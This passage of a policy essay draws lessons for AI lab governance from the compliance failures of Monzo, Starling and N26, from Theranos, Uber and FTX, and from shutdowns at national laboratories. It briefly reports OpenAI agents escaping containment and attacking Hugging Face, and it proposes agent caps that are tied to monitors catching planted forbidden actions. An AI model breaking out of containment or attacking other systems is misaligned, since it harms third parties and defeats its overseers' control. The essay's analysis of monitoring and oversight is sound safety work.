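| Fine, after a 30% discount for settling | £21.1 million | £29.0 million |

Most of the breaches seem to have come from disorganization. Starling's engineers had to change the software to enforce the restriction, but nobody had told them about it. Internal audit didn't learn of it until late 2022, and senior managers disagreed about who was responsible. A law firm found that some key employees at Monzo were unaware of the bank's restriction too. Starling earned only about £900,000 from the customers it should have refused, about £18 each, so greed is an unlikely explanation.

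In January 2023, Starling began testing its compliance daily, and breaches fell sharply. But it did not report a month without a breach until April 2024, about two and a half years after the restriction began. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the FCA's findings in full and apologized.

The FCA calculated an initial penalty of £805,250 for Monzo's breaches of the restriction, then added £10 million to deter other banks. One reason was that the FCA generally relies on firms to check their own compliance, so breaches are likely to go undetected. AI labs would be even harder to check from outside, so a supervisor that restricts a lab should require independent testing from the first day.

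### Why controls fall behind

A bank's customers can increase tenfold in a few years, but its controls improve in steps, such as when it fills a vacant job or joins a fraud database. Between steps, its controls stay the same while the business grows.

Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later, which at a steady rate means doubling about every 15 months. In August 2018 it compared a random sample of its customers with a national fraud database, and 8.72% matched, which the database's operator considered high. Monzo began checking applicants against the database in July 2020, 23 months after the test. At the steady rate, its customer numbers would have nearly tripled in that time. Monzo also had no permanent head of money laundering reporting for 18 months, long enough at that rate for its customer numbers to more than double. A bank growing by 3% a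 year would have added only about 6% to its customer numbers in 23 months.

Monzo's revenue also came late, rising from £2.7 million in 2018, less than £5 per customer, to £154 million in 2022, about £27 per customer. So when the FCA first warned Monzo, the bank would have had to pay for better controls with investors' money. Low revenue is a weaker excuse for an AI lab that raises billions before it sells anything.

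A control can also fall behind because nobody revisits a setting. Starling checked its customers against the sanctions list once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was small, and checked new customers only after they had joined. Between 2017 and 2023 it added an average of about 590,000 customers a year, or nearly 23,000 every 14 days, which is more than half its total in 2017. The same interval therefore left far more new customers unchecked than it had when the bank was small.

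Catching up took a lot of work. Monzo reviewed 217,000 existing customers and had closed the accounts of 44,163 of them by early 2022. Starling checked almost four million past payments and had to deal with 795,712 alerts, which took 16 months. The PRA's warning about cost is plausible, but nobody has published what building the controls earlier would have cost either bank.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A lab could guard against such gaps by recording how much each control was designed to handle, such as the number of agents one monitoring team can follow, and reviewing the control whenever the volume doubles. An annual review would be too slow for a company whose use of agents doubles every few months.

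### N26 and the cap on new customers

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, took a blunter approach with N26, a Berlin bank that received its license in 2016. In May 2021 it ordered the bank to improve its controls against money laundering and appointed a special commissioner, an outsider who monitors progress for the supervisor (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). That November it limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month and capped its exposure to loans secured by property at €500 million (BaFin, 2021). A special commissioner would monitor these measures too. In its formal notice, BaFin blamed the shortcomings in N26's risk management on the bank's "substantial growth".

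BaFin said it could loosen the limits gradually as N26 fixed the problems. Kurier's *N26-Bilanz veröffentlicht* reports that BaFin removed the customer cap entirely in the summer of 2024, after more than two and a half years. The Business Times' *German regulator orders oversight, limits on GIC-backed online bank N26* reports that a special audit the same year found serious deficiencies elsewhere in the bank, in risk management, complaint handling and lending. The first period of monitoring ended some time before December 2025, when BaFin sent in a new monitor, required more capital and banned new mortgages in the Netherlands. The second monitor was apparently still in place in late 2026.

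Verdict reported in October 2021 that N26 had raised $900 million, at a valuation of more than $9 billion, even as it agreed to limit its growth. Radio Mülheim's *N26-Mitbegründer zieht sich aus operativem Geschäft zurück* reports that many investors later pressed for the two founders to go because of the bank's repeated trouble with BaFin. Both have since stepped down from running the bank.

A cap on all new customers is easy to check, because the supervisor needs to look at only one number a month. The British restrictions were better targeted, since most applicants could still open accounts. But Monzo had to apply 19 separate definitions of high risk and Starling 20, and each added another chance of error.

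### Revolut's wait for a license

Revolut applied for a British banking license in 2021. It received one with restrictions in July 2024 and full permission on March 11, 2026. The restricted stage should take at most 12 months, but Revolut spent about 20 in it. By the time it got full permission, it had 13 million customers in Britain, whom it had served under an electronic money license, a lighter license that doesn't allow ordinary bank lending. *Revolut switches customers to bank accounts* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began moving existing customers to the new bank in August 2026.

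Regulators worried that Revolut's risk controls could not keep up with its growth overseas, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Straits Times' *Revolut gets full UK banking licence after years-long wait*. Nik Storonsky, Revolut's chief executive, complained of "extreme bureaucracy" and overcautious regulation. According to City AM's *Revolut lands full UK banking licence after four-year wait*, Revolut was the largest company ever to enter the restricted stage. The article also says the governor of the Bank of England blocked a meeting between Revolut and its regulators that the finance minister had wanted, reportedly to keep supervision independent of politics.

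The restricted stage works well for a company with no customers, because mistakes with £50,000 of deposits cannot hurt many people. Revolut was already huge, so for years most of the risk was outside the restricted stage, and its British customers went without deposit insurance. A new licensing system for frontier AI would have the same problem, since the leading labs already have millions of users and run powerful models internally. The authority would need interim conditions for existing companies while it considered their applications.

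### Speed, cost and competition

Newer banks have complained about the whole system as well as individual decisions. When the PRA consulted on its policy, respondents said it was doing too little to remove barriers to growth, particularly on capital and the proportionality of its rules. The PRA replied that the policy concerned a bank's first five years and would not change, according to Better Regulation's *The PRA's approach once banks are established* (2021), which reproduces the reply.

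Some evidence suggests that supervision weakened individual competitors. N26 has grown more slowly than Revolut and Trade Republic, a rival in Berlin. Presse Augsburg's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 "mindestens verdoppeln"* cites financial sources who attribute this largely to marketing cuts that BaFin had pressed for. onvista's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026) reports that chief executive Mike Dargan would not say in November whether BaFin had lifted its limit on marketing spending, and that he rejected the criticism that bureaucrats had taken over the company. In 2025, N26 made its first annual profit, €1.6 million, while Revolut made €1.5 billion, according to El Español's *N26, el neobanco que abrió camino en Europa, logra su primer año* (2026).

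The gap had other causes, including an overseas expansion that N26 partly abandoned. The rivals that gained on N26 were also young companies, so competition among banks may not have suffered much. In Britain, the clearest harm is that Revolut could not offer ordinary bank loans while it waited, so the established banks faced one fewer competitor. Nobody can know how much borrowers lost, because that depends on how well Revolut would have lent.

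Monzo's customers more than doubled between February 2022 and April 2025, to over 12 million, even though it was restricted from accepting high-risk customers for nearly all of that time. Monzo also built the controls as it grew. The outside expert the FCA made it hire reported in August 2024 that the bank had fully met all but one of the recommendations, and it met the last one that November. Its chief executive, TS Anil, said the problems were "firmly in the past" (Fortune, 2025).

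So regulators can make a fast-growing software company build proper controls without destroying it, though it may take years. Monzo's restriction ended more than seven years after the first warning. But all four banks survived and had raised a lot of money, and a start-up that gave up because of the cost wouldn't have received a final notice. The notices describe the banks' controls, but they don't measure how much less money criminals laundered through the banks afterward.

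### Growth caps for AI labs

Money laundering was a familiar hazard. The FCA could compare the questions Monzo asked its customers with those the law required, and Starling could check its screening settings against the official sanctions list. Nobody has a similar list of the ways a new model might go wrong. A supervisor could therefore require a lab to fix known weaknesses, such as gaps in monitoring, but it could be much less confident in certifying that the lab had found them all.

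A cap also has to limit something that increases the harm. BaFin's cap on new customers made sense because more customers gave criminals more accounts to use. A cap on new users would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were not serving customers. For a lab, a better cap would limit the number of agents that run with tools, the systems they can reach, or the compute in the next training run. It would have to tighten as models improved, because ten strong agents may be more dangerous than a thousand weak ones.

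Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab may run at most 500 agents with access to tools. The limit rises to 1,000 once testers from outside the research teams have planted 100 forbidden actions in the agents' records and the lab's monitors have caught at least 95. The lab must pass a harder test before it doubles the number again. If the monitors later catch only 80, the limit returns to 500. This rule would link growth to the quality of one control and give researchers who want more agents a reason to help improve the monitoring. Software should enforce the limit, and the engineers who write it should know why the limit exists.

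The PRA's timetable would not suit a lab, though. Five years to mature controls is reasonable for a bank that begins with few deposits, but a lab releasing a model every four weeks would put out about 65 in that time, and an early one might already be dangerous. A model's abilities and who has access to it should determine when the lab must meet each standard, whatever the company's age.

Someone must also be able to impose the conditions. British supervisors call restrictions like Monzo's voluntary because the bank applies for them, but they become part of its license, and the FCA can fine a bank that breaks them. The White House Accord is voluntary in the ordinary sense. Until a public authority can license labs, the closest substitute is a limit that a lab's board sets and only the board can raise, with an outside tester reporting directly to the board. That would be weaker than BaFin's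 cap, because the directors could remove the limit when a rival pulled ahead.

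## When growth outran control: Theranos, Uber and FTX

The fintech banks had supervisors who could slow their growth until the controls caught up. Theranos, Uber and FTX grew under much looser outside control. Juries convicted the founders of Theranos and FTX of fraud, while Uber's self-driving unit mostly neglected dangers it knew about. A risk department is much better at preventing neglect than fraud, so Uber better supports the argument, often made from all three cases, that a start-up needs one early. Uber is also the closest of the three to an AI lab, because it was testing an unreliable new system in public.

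### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the Securities and Exchange Commission accused her and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, of deceiving investors for years to raise more than $700 million. It alleged that the company's own analyzer could do only a few tests and that Theranos ran most patients' samples on other manufacturers' machines. Investors heard that 2014 revenue would exceed $100 million, but it was little more than $100,000.

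Theranos did have someone whose duty was to object, because American clinical laboratories must have a director who is legally responsible for the accuracy of their results. Adam Rosendorff held that job when Theranos started testing Walgreens customers in September 2013. He testified at Holmes's trial that he had warned her shortly beforehand that the laboratory was not ready. Balwani, a software executive with no laboratory training, ran the laboratory day to day. After Rosendorff resigned in November 2014, the company appointed Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who testified that he had worked five to ten hours in total by the following summer. In a letter to the company, the federal laboratory regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, later held Dhawan responsible for every deficiency its inspectors found (CMS, 2016).

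Junior staff objected too. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that employees removed outlying results so the machines would pass their quality checks. Her colleague Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes about similar problems, and Balwani sent an insulting reply. Shultz then told his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, but his grandfather believed Holmes. Cheung and Tyler Shultz resigned in April 2014.

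The board that year also included Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of defense, two former senators and a former chief executive of Wells Fargo. Two of the directors were doctors, but none had made a career in laboratory testing. Better-qualified directors would still have had little power. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, Holmes's shares carried 99.7% of the votes from December 2013, so the directors could advise her but not dismiss her. (OpenAI's directors did have that power when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he was back within days.)

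An early outside check on Theranos failed. Carreyrou writes that when a state inspector visited in December 2013, nobody showed the inspector the room that held the company's own machines. The check that worked began when Cheung wrote to the federal regulator in September 2015. Its inspectors arrived within days, and Carreyrou published his first article in October.

The inspectors found five serious deficiencies and judged that one, in hematology, put patients in immediate jeopardy. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had deficiencies in hematology. According to Dark Daily (2016), the problems included a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of blood thinners. KQED reported that the regulator announced the danger in January 2016 but would not release the detailed findings until it had approved the company's plan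 to correct the problems. Until then, doctors could not learn exactly what had gone wrong. In March the regulator rejected the corrections as not credible, and in July it revoked the laboratory's certificate, more than two years after Cheung and Shultz had resigned.

### Uber

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote that the company's human resources staff had protected a manager who harassed her because he was a high performer. Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling, where the former attorney general Eric Holder was a partner, to investigate. The firm interviewed more than 200 people. Its recommendations show that Uber, with more than 12,000 employees, had few ordinary controls. Covington & Burling (2017) advised the company to require receipts for expenses, track complaints so that managers could spot repeat offenders, and add independent directors. It also recommended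 letting compliance staff and internal auditors take serious problems to the board's audit committee without going through the chief executive. The board unanimously approved the recommendations in June.

Covington was asked to examine the workplace, so its recommendations did not cover how Uber tested self-driving cars. That autumn the self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. On March 18, 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

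The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and the company's operators regularly saw people do so. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognized an emergency. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before responding, in case the alarm was false, and then not to brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. The car hit her at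 39 miles per hour.

Two other safeguards might have saved her. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had moved to one operator per car after a new tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behavior, and it told investigators that the change allowed it to test more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

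The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. So the person running the test fleet was also the one who should have challenged the decision to remove the second operator.

The unit also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 of them by watching video from cameras inside the cars. They fired nine and retrained the other nine. But the unit kept a record only when a check found a violation, so nobody could say how many checks it had made. The 18 violations would be a rate of about 7% if supervisors had checked all 254 Tempe operators, but 50% if they had checked only 36.

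*The Information* reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving group, had written to executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were having too many accidents. He recommended going back to two operators per car and running far fewer cars. Even a good safety department might not have acted on this within five days, but it would probably have seen the same accident reports earlier.

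Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan, or even an application, before testing a car with an operator inside. California required a permit, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for one. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor suspended the testing eight days after Herzberg died. The courts punished only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

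Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had put a second operator back in each car, turned Volvo's braking back on and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away. It had also set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager, moved the operator training and operational safety teams into it, and made them independent of the developers. Any employee could ask to halt testing. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

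Uber's self-driving unit expected to take four or five years to put in place a full safety management system, the formal process airlines use to keep looking for new risks and checking that existing controls work. The NTSB thought the unit's organizational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but Uber agreed to sell the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020, before that could be tested.

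The lesson for an AI lab is fairly optimistic. Uber put its most important safeguards in place in nine months, including several it had previously removed or switched off, such as the second operator and Volvo's braking. It would be much cheaper to keep the safeguards and require someone outside the development team to agree before anyone removes one.

### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried and two colleagues started in 2019. It held customers' money and digital coins while they traded. Bankman-Fried also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, John Ray, a lawyer who had managed Enron's liquidation, replaced him as chief executive.

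Six days later, Ray (2022) told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Alameda's last balance sheet listed $13.5 billion in assets, but Ray had no confidence in it because it was unaudited and produced under Bankman-Fried. About 30% of the total was loans to insiders and their companies, including $1 billion to Bankman-Fried. The American exchange's balance sheet left out the coins customers had deposited. The group had no accurate list of its bank accounts, and many of its companies had never held a board meeting, according to Fortune (2022).

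Ray's team published a longer account in April 2023, after reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing 19 employees. FTX could not produce a complete list of its employees when it filed for bankruptcy, according to BNN Bloomberg. Staff got transfers of tens of millions of dollars approved through messages that then disappeared (quoted in The National, 2023). Bankman-Fried joked in one message that "We sometimes find $50m of assets lying around that we lost track of" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Ray's team had a reason to blame the former managers, since it was trying to recover money from them. But three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and described much of the same conduct under oath.

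FTX also had people whose titles suggested control. It employed a chief regulatory officer and in-house lawyers, and two outside accounting firms audited parts of the group, as Internal Auditor notes. Ray distrusted those audited statements as well, and in 2024 one of the firms, Prager Metis, settled SEC charges over its work for FTX without admitting wrongdoing. The group had no internal audit function, and Blockworks' *8 New Findings About FTX From Exchange's New Management* quotes Ray's team calling its board oversight "effectively non-existent". Bankman-Fried and two engineers, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made nearly every important decision.

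Brett Harrison, president of the American exchange, raised concerns about how the company was run. According to Daniel (2023), management cut his bonus and he resigned. Ray's team also found that the company had dismissed an in-house lawyer within three months of hiring, after the lawyer questioned Alameda's lack of controls. Engineers had exempted Alameda from the rules that applied to other customers. CryptoPotato reported a finding that Singh had changed the exchange's software so that Alameda could withdraw unlimited amounts. At the 2023 trial, Wang testified that Alameda had a $65 billion credit line.

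The outside investors had little power to object. About 600 of them together owned roughly a quarter of the main exchange, and Ray knew of none that owned more than 2%. The press and the customers eventually stopped FTX. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets consisted largely of a coin that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had lent to Alameda, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the report.

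### What controls can do about fraud

At his trial, Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was failing to hire a chief risk officer and a risk management team. He was claiming neglect, but the jury found that he had knowingly taken customers' money and convicted him on all seven counts. A chief risk officer whom he had appointed and could dismiss would probably have been treated the same way as the lawyer.

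When leaders intend to deceive, they can choose who does the checking and what the checkers see. In 2010 Mark Beasley and colleagues studied 347 cases of alleged accounting fraud at American public companies between 1998 and 2007. The SEC had named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of them. The companies' boards looked much like those of similar companies with no known fraud. Enron collapsed in a fraud even though it had a risk control group of about 150 people who reviewed its deals.

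Checks outside the leaders' control have a better record. According to Ray's declaration, several American-licensed FTX subsidiaries, including the derivatives exchange LedgerX and a securities broker, appeared to be solvent. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money again in February 2023 because Japanese law had required the local company to keep it separate. The American subsidiaries were small and FTX had bought some of them only recently, so Bankman-Fried may also have had less time or reason to empty them. But the Japanese rule governed who held the money, and it worked whether or not the managers were honest.

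Ordinary controls work better against neglect, because most people in a neglectful company have no reason to defeat them. Nobody at Uber wanted its operators to watch television. A safety manager who sampled the videos every week would probably have discovered the habit, and few colleagues would have had a motive to stop her. However, Uber's security chief did hide a 2016 data breach from federal investigators, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

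Neglect can also make fraud easier. FTX had no reliable accounts, so employees who might have noticed missing money had no figures to check against. Basic record-keeping is therefore worth requiring even if a company's leaders may be dishonest, because it gives whistleblowers and supervisors evidence they can use.

An AI lab's internal safety department would therefore probably help prevent careless containment of a model, but it would do little against a chief executive determined to conceal test results. Countering that concealment would take an evaluator or authority with its own access to the model, and a protected way for employees to contact that body. The White House Accord provides for an outside auditor, but the FTX audits show that an auditor chosen by the company may miss a great deal.

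### Companies that grew without risk departments

These three companies are famous because they went wrong. To learn whether a missing risk department makes failure more likely, we would also need to know how many successful companies lacked one.

If 90% of fast-growing start-ups had no independent risk function, and having one did not affect whether they failed, the chance that three failed companies all lacked one would be 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. Three such failures would then be almost no evidence that a risk function matters. If only half of start-ups lacked one, the chance would be 12.5%, and the three cases would be modest evidence. Nobody seems to have measured the true share.

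Many companies have grown quickly and succeeded without formal risk controls. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in 2014, and it almost certainly had no risk department. A failure at WhatsApp would mostly have meant late or leaked messages, which could be serious for some users but would rarely have killed anyone.

Binance, a competitor of FTX, is a harder case for supporters of formal controls. It became the world's largest crypto exchange and survived the panic that followed FTX's collapse. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to breaking American money laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, after prosecutors accused it of putting growth ahead of compliance. It did not appoint a board of directors until 2024. Binance's owners did extremely well without adequate controls, and other people bore much of the harm.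 Uber prospered too, and made its first annual operating profit in 2023. A count of business successes would therefore include both as companies that succeeded without adequate controls.

Missing safety paperwork was common in Uber's industry. According to the NTSB, 62 developers had permits to test automated vehicles in California by late 2019, but only 16 had sent federal regulators a voluntary assessment of their own safety. Most of the others had not killed a pedestrian, but some had hardly driven, and a company can have a good safety department without filing a voluntary form.

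So the three cases don't show how much a risk department lowers the chance of failure, but they are better evidence of how particular harms happened. The NTSB traced a death to specific decisions, some of which an independent safety manager could have challenged, and that finding holds however many other companies made the same decisions without harm. The comparison with WhatsApp also suggests that a start-up can probably wait safely to set up a risk department if its worst mistake would be small or reversible, but a lab whose agents can break into other companies' systems shouldn't wait.

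### Signs that an outsider could check

Theranos, Uber's self-driving unit and FTX shared some habits that a director or supervisor could have noticed before the harm became public.

| Sign | Theranos | Uber's self-driving unit | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who must deliver also judges the safety | Balwani, the president, ran the laboratory | The head of operations was also the safety manager | Bankman-Fried controlled both the exchange and Alameda |
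| Insiders weaken a safeguard on their own authority | Staff removed outlying results from quality checks | The unit switched off Volvo's braking and removed the second operator | Engineers exempted Alameda from customers' limits |
| The company can't produce basic evidence of control | It could not show the regulator credible corrections | It could not say how often it checked its operators | It had no full list of accounts or employees |
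| Warnings go only to the people responsible for the problem | Shultz wrote to Holmes, and Balwani answered | Miller wrote to the executives in charge of testing | Harrison took his complaint to Bankman-Fried's circle and lost part of his bonus |

Many companies that never collapse would show one or two of these signs, and Binance might have shown all four, so the signs justify an investigation but don't predict a collapse. The third sign is the easiest to check at an AI lab, because a director needs no technical knowledge to ask how many training and test runs used tools last month and how many of those someone monitored. Asking this before the attack on Hugging Face would have revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring all such runs.

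## National laboratories and universities as an alternative model

Uber's test cars and OpenAI's escaped agents both did harm during research. Banks have little experience with harm of this kind because they don't run experiments, whereas research laboratories do, sometimes with plutonium or live viruses. Many AI researchers also trained at universities, so they may accept safety rules from scientists more readily than from a credit committee.

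Contractors run all but one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The laboratories plan dangerous work much more formally than universities do. They have also had to shut down some of it for months or years.

### One experiment in five steps

Suppose a chemist at a national laboratory needs to use tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air. Since 1996 the Department of Energy has expected its laboratories to plan such work through Integrated Safety Management. The department's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011) sets out five core functions, which the chemist would go through in order.

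1. Define the scope of work. She writes down that she will move 50 milliliters from a bottle to a flask, in a particular fume hood, with a trained colleague beside her.
2. Analyze the hazards. The liquid comes dissolved in a flammable solvent, so a spill could set her clothes alight, and any other solvents in the hood would feed the fire.
3. Develop and implement hazard controls. She clears the hood, fills the equipment with argon, chooses a glass syringe over a plastic one, divides the transfer into small portions and puts on a fire-resistant coat.
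4. Perform work within controls. Her group leader confirms that everything is in place and authorizes the transfer. If the bottle turns out to hold a stronger solution, the plan no longer covers it and she stops.
5. Provide feedback and continuous improvement. The needle clogged, so she changes the written procedure before anyone repeats the work.

The policy also has seven guiding principles. Line managers, from the group leader up to the laboratory director, are responsible for safety and can't pass that duty to a safety office. Everyone must know who may approve what. People need the skills their duties require, so a group leader who has never handled tert-butyllithium should get help before judging the plan. Managers must give safety enough money and time. They must evaluate hazards and agree on standards before work starts. Controls must fit the work, so weighing table salt needs far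 less paperwork than handling tert-butyllithium. Finally, before an operation begins, managers must settle the conditions for starting and running it.

The department makes these principles binding through its contracts. Under a standard clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), the department and the contractor agree on the conditions for an operation, and the level of authority needed depends on how dangerous the operation is. If the contractor leaves a violation unresolved or creates an imminent danger, a federal official can stop the work, and the contractor gets no extra time or fee for the delay.

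A bank's credit officer works outside the lending division and can refuse a loan. At a national laboratory, a chemist's group leader wants the experiment to succeed, so the leader's approval is less independent. But the leader understands the dangerous step and has to approve it before it happens. Federal officials provide the independent check by overseeing the contractor that runs the laboratory.

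### How contractors check themselves

Federal officials can't inspect everything in a laboratory, so they rely on contractors to find their own problems. A Department of Energy order (2011) requires each contractor to have an "assurance system". The contractor must inspect its own work, list the problems it finds and rank them by risk. For serious problems, it must also analyze the causes, correct the problems and later check that the corrections worked. The department approves the contractor's description of the system and can then adjust its own inspections. It may send fewer inspectors to a contractor that reliably catches its mistakes, so that they can spend their time on the most dangerous work.

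This is efficient if the department can tell a good assurance system from a bad one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined three contractors that clean up old nuclear sites. It found in *DOE Contracting* (2026) that two of the department's local offices had rated their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective" or setting criteria. One of the two was at Hanford, in Washington state, where the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40% of the most serious problems it sampled.

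In 2024, the department's independent inspectors had reported similar failures. Contractors at nine sites had mishandled a quarter of a sample of about 4,000 problems, and four of the contractors had labeled hundreds of violations of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements. The GAO's three cases concerned cleanup, so they may not represent research laboratories. But the weakness is relevant to the White House Accord, under which each company's internal team will judge whether controls work before anyone has agreed on a minimum standard.

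### Los Alamos stops work in 2004

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, is one of the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons. On July 16, 2004, its director suspended all work except what he considered critical. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partially blinded an undergraduate, and two classified computer disks had apparently gone missing. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover it up.

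According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities during the stand-down. They rated 341 as low risk, 25 as moderate and 18 as the most hazardous, such as work with nuclear materials. Nearly all the low-risk activities resumed within about a month, but some of the most hazardous did not resume until February 2005. Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and managers had to deal with over 400 of them before work could restart.

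The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and the government's upper limit was $370 million. The GAO trusted neither figure because employees had never recorded the hours they spent on the shutdown. The government agreed to pay nearly all of the cost. The laboratory put its classified disks into 20 guarded vaults and destroyed about 15,000 that it didn't need. Almost all its programs had caught up by the autumn of 2005, although the weapons scientists had less time to analyze their tests.

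The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that an investigation later concluded the two missing disks had never existed. The department still found severe security weaknesses and cut the University of California's $8.7 million fee for running the laboratory by $5.1 million, about 4% of the lower estimate of the shutdown's cost. In June 2006 a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. The GAO noted that the department had decided to open the contract to competition in 2003, before the shutdown.

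### The plutonium shutdown of 2013

Plutonium starts a chain reaction if too much of it is too close together, and the burst of radiation can kill everyone nearby. In August 2011, technicians at Los Alamos put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. A supervisor noticed and had a technician move them apart by hand. That was also dangerous, because a human body reflects neutrons back into the metal, and it broke the rules, which required everyone to leave. A more senior official let other work in the room continue.

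The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) reports that after the near-disaster at Los Alamos, 12 of the 14 engineers who guarded against such accidents quit over the incident and what they saw as management's indifference. The figure comes from Doug Bowen, who had led their work. The Department of Energy's *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) confirms the departures. By June 27, 2013, when the laboratory's director paused work with plutonium and similar materials, two specialists remained, and the laboratory estimated that it needed about 25.

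The laboratory restarted the less risky operations first, with lower limits on how much plutonium workers could have in one place. It rewrote procedures, retrained workers and rebuilt the specialist team. Federal reviewers found in 2015 that work had resumed safely, but that managers were already cutting the resources meant to sustain the improvements. Parts of the building were still closed in 2017. In its annual report that year, the department found that Los Alamos had broken the rules for preventing accidental chain reactions three times as often as the department's other 23 nuclear sites combined.

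Idling the building cost up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity, according to an internal report. At that rate, the total until June 2017 would be nearly $2 billion, though the true figure must be lower because some work resumed earlier. The government proposed a fine of just over $500,000, equal to about nine hours of lost work at the same rate, and then dropped it. But it decided not to extend the consortium's contract, partly because of the safety record.

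Integrated Safety Management was in force during both failures. Los Alamos policy made line managers responsible for safety, but they let the experts leave. The two shutdowns also show that a laboratory can stop dangerous work for a long time and survive, at least if it is government-funded.

### Complaints about oversight, and looser orders

The laboratories' managers have long complained about the opposite problem. The congressionally chartered Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015) criticized "transactional" oversight, in which federal officials checked individual decisions, such as purchases and conference trips, instead of judging whether the contractor ran the laboratory well. The commission wanted the department to decide what research it needed and let the laboratories decide how to do it. *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional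 Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016) described the commission's report as the latest of many studies to find the relationship dysfunctional. The department largely agreed with the commission.

The commission's complaint and the shutdowns are compatible, because officials can spend their time approving travel while a team of 14 safety engineers shrinks to two.

The second Trump administration has loosened the rules considerably. In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright eased the rules on construction projects and staffing, drawing on ideas from the 17 laboratory directors (Zhang 2025, *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories*). The GAO warned in July 2026 that fewer independent reviews of construction could let problems go unnoticed, and that the department had set no measures for judging the change. In January 2026 Wright ended the principle that exposure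 to radiation should be as low as reasonably achievable (Camacho 2026, *DOE kills radiation safety standard*).

The department then reviewed about 80 internal orders in Project Velocity. Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reports that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that reviews the department's safety standards, raised concerns in March. The board could not identify which standards to review in fiscal 2026 because the department had apparently changed how it manages and communicates revisions. The department published the results on August 13. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the department had revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in that laboratory's contract.

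The basic structure is still in place. Berkeley Lab says the changes don't weaken integrated safety management, and the department reissued its order on independent oversight that month. But Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* shows that eight orders were removed from the particle physics laboratory's contract on August 18, including those on accident reporting and the handling of technical dissent. The department may have moved those duties elsewhere, and it is too early to see any effect in the accident record.

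### Universities

On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing tert-butyllithium into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid ignited and set fire to her sweater. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. A UCLA safety inspector had found people in the same laboratory working without coats about two months before the fire, and the laboratory had not corrected the problem by then.

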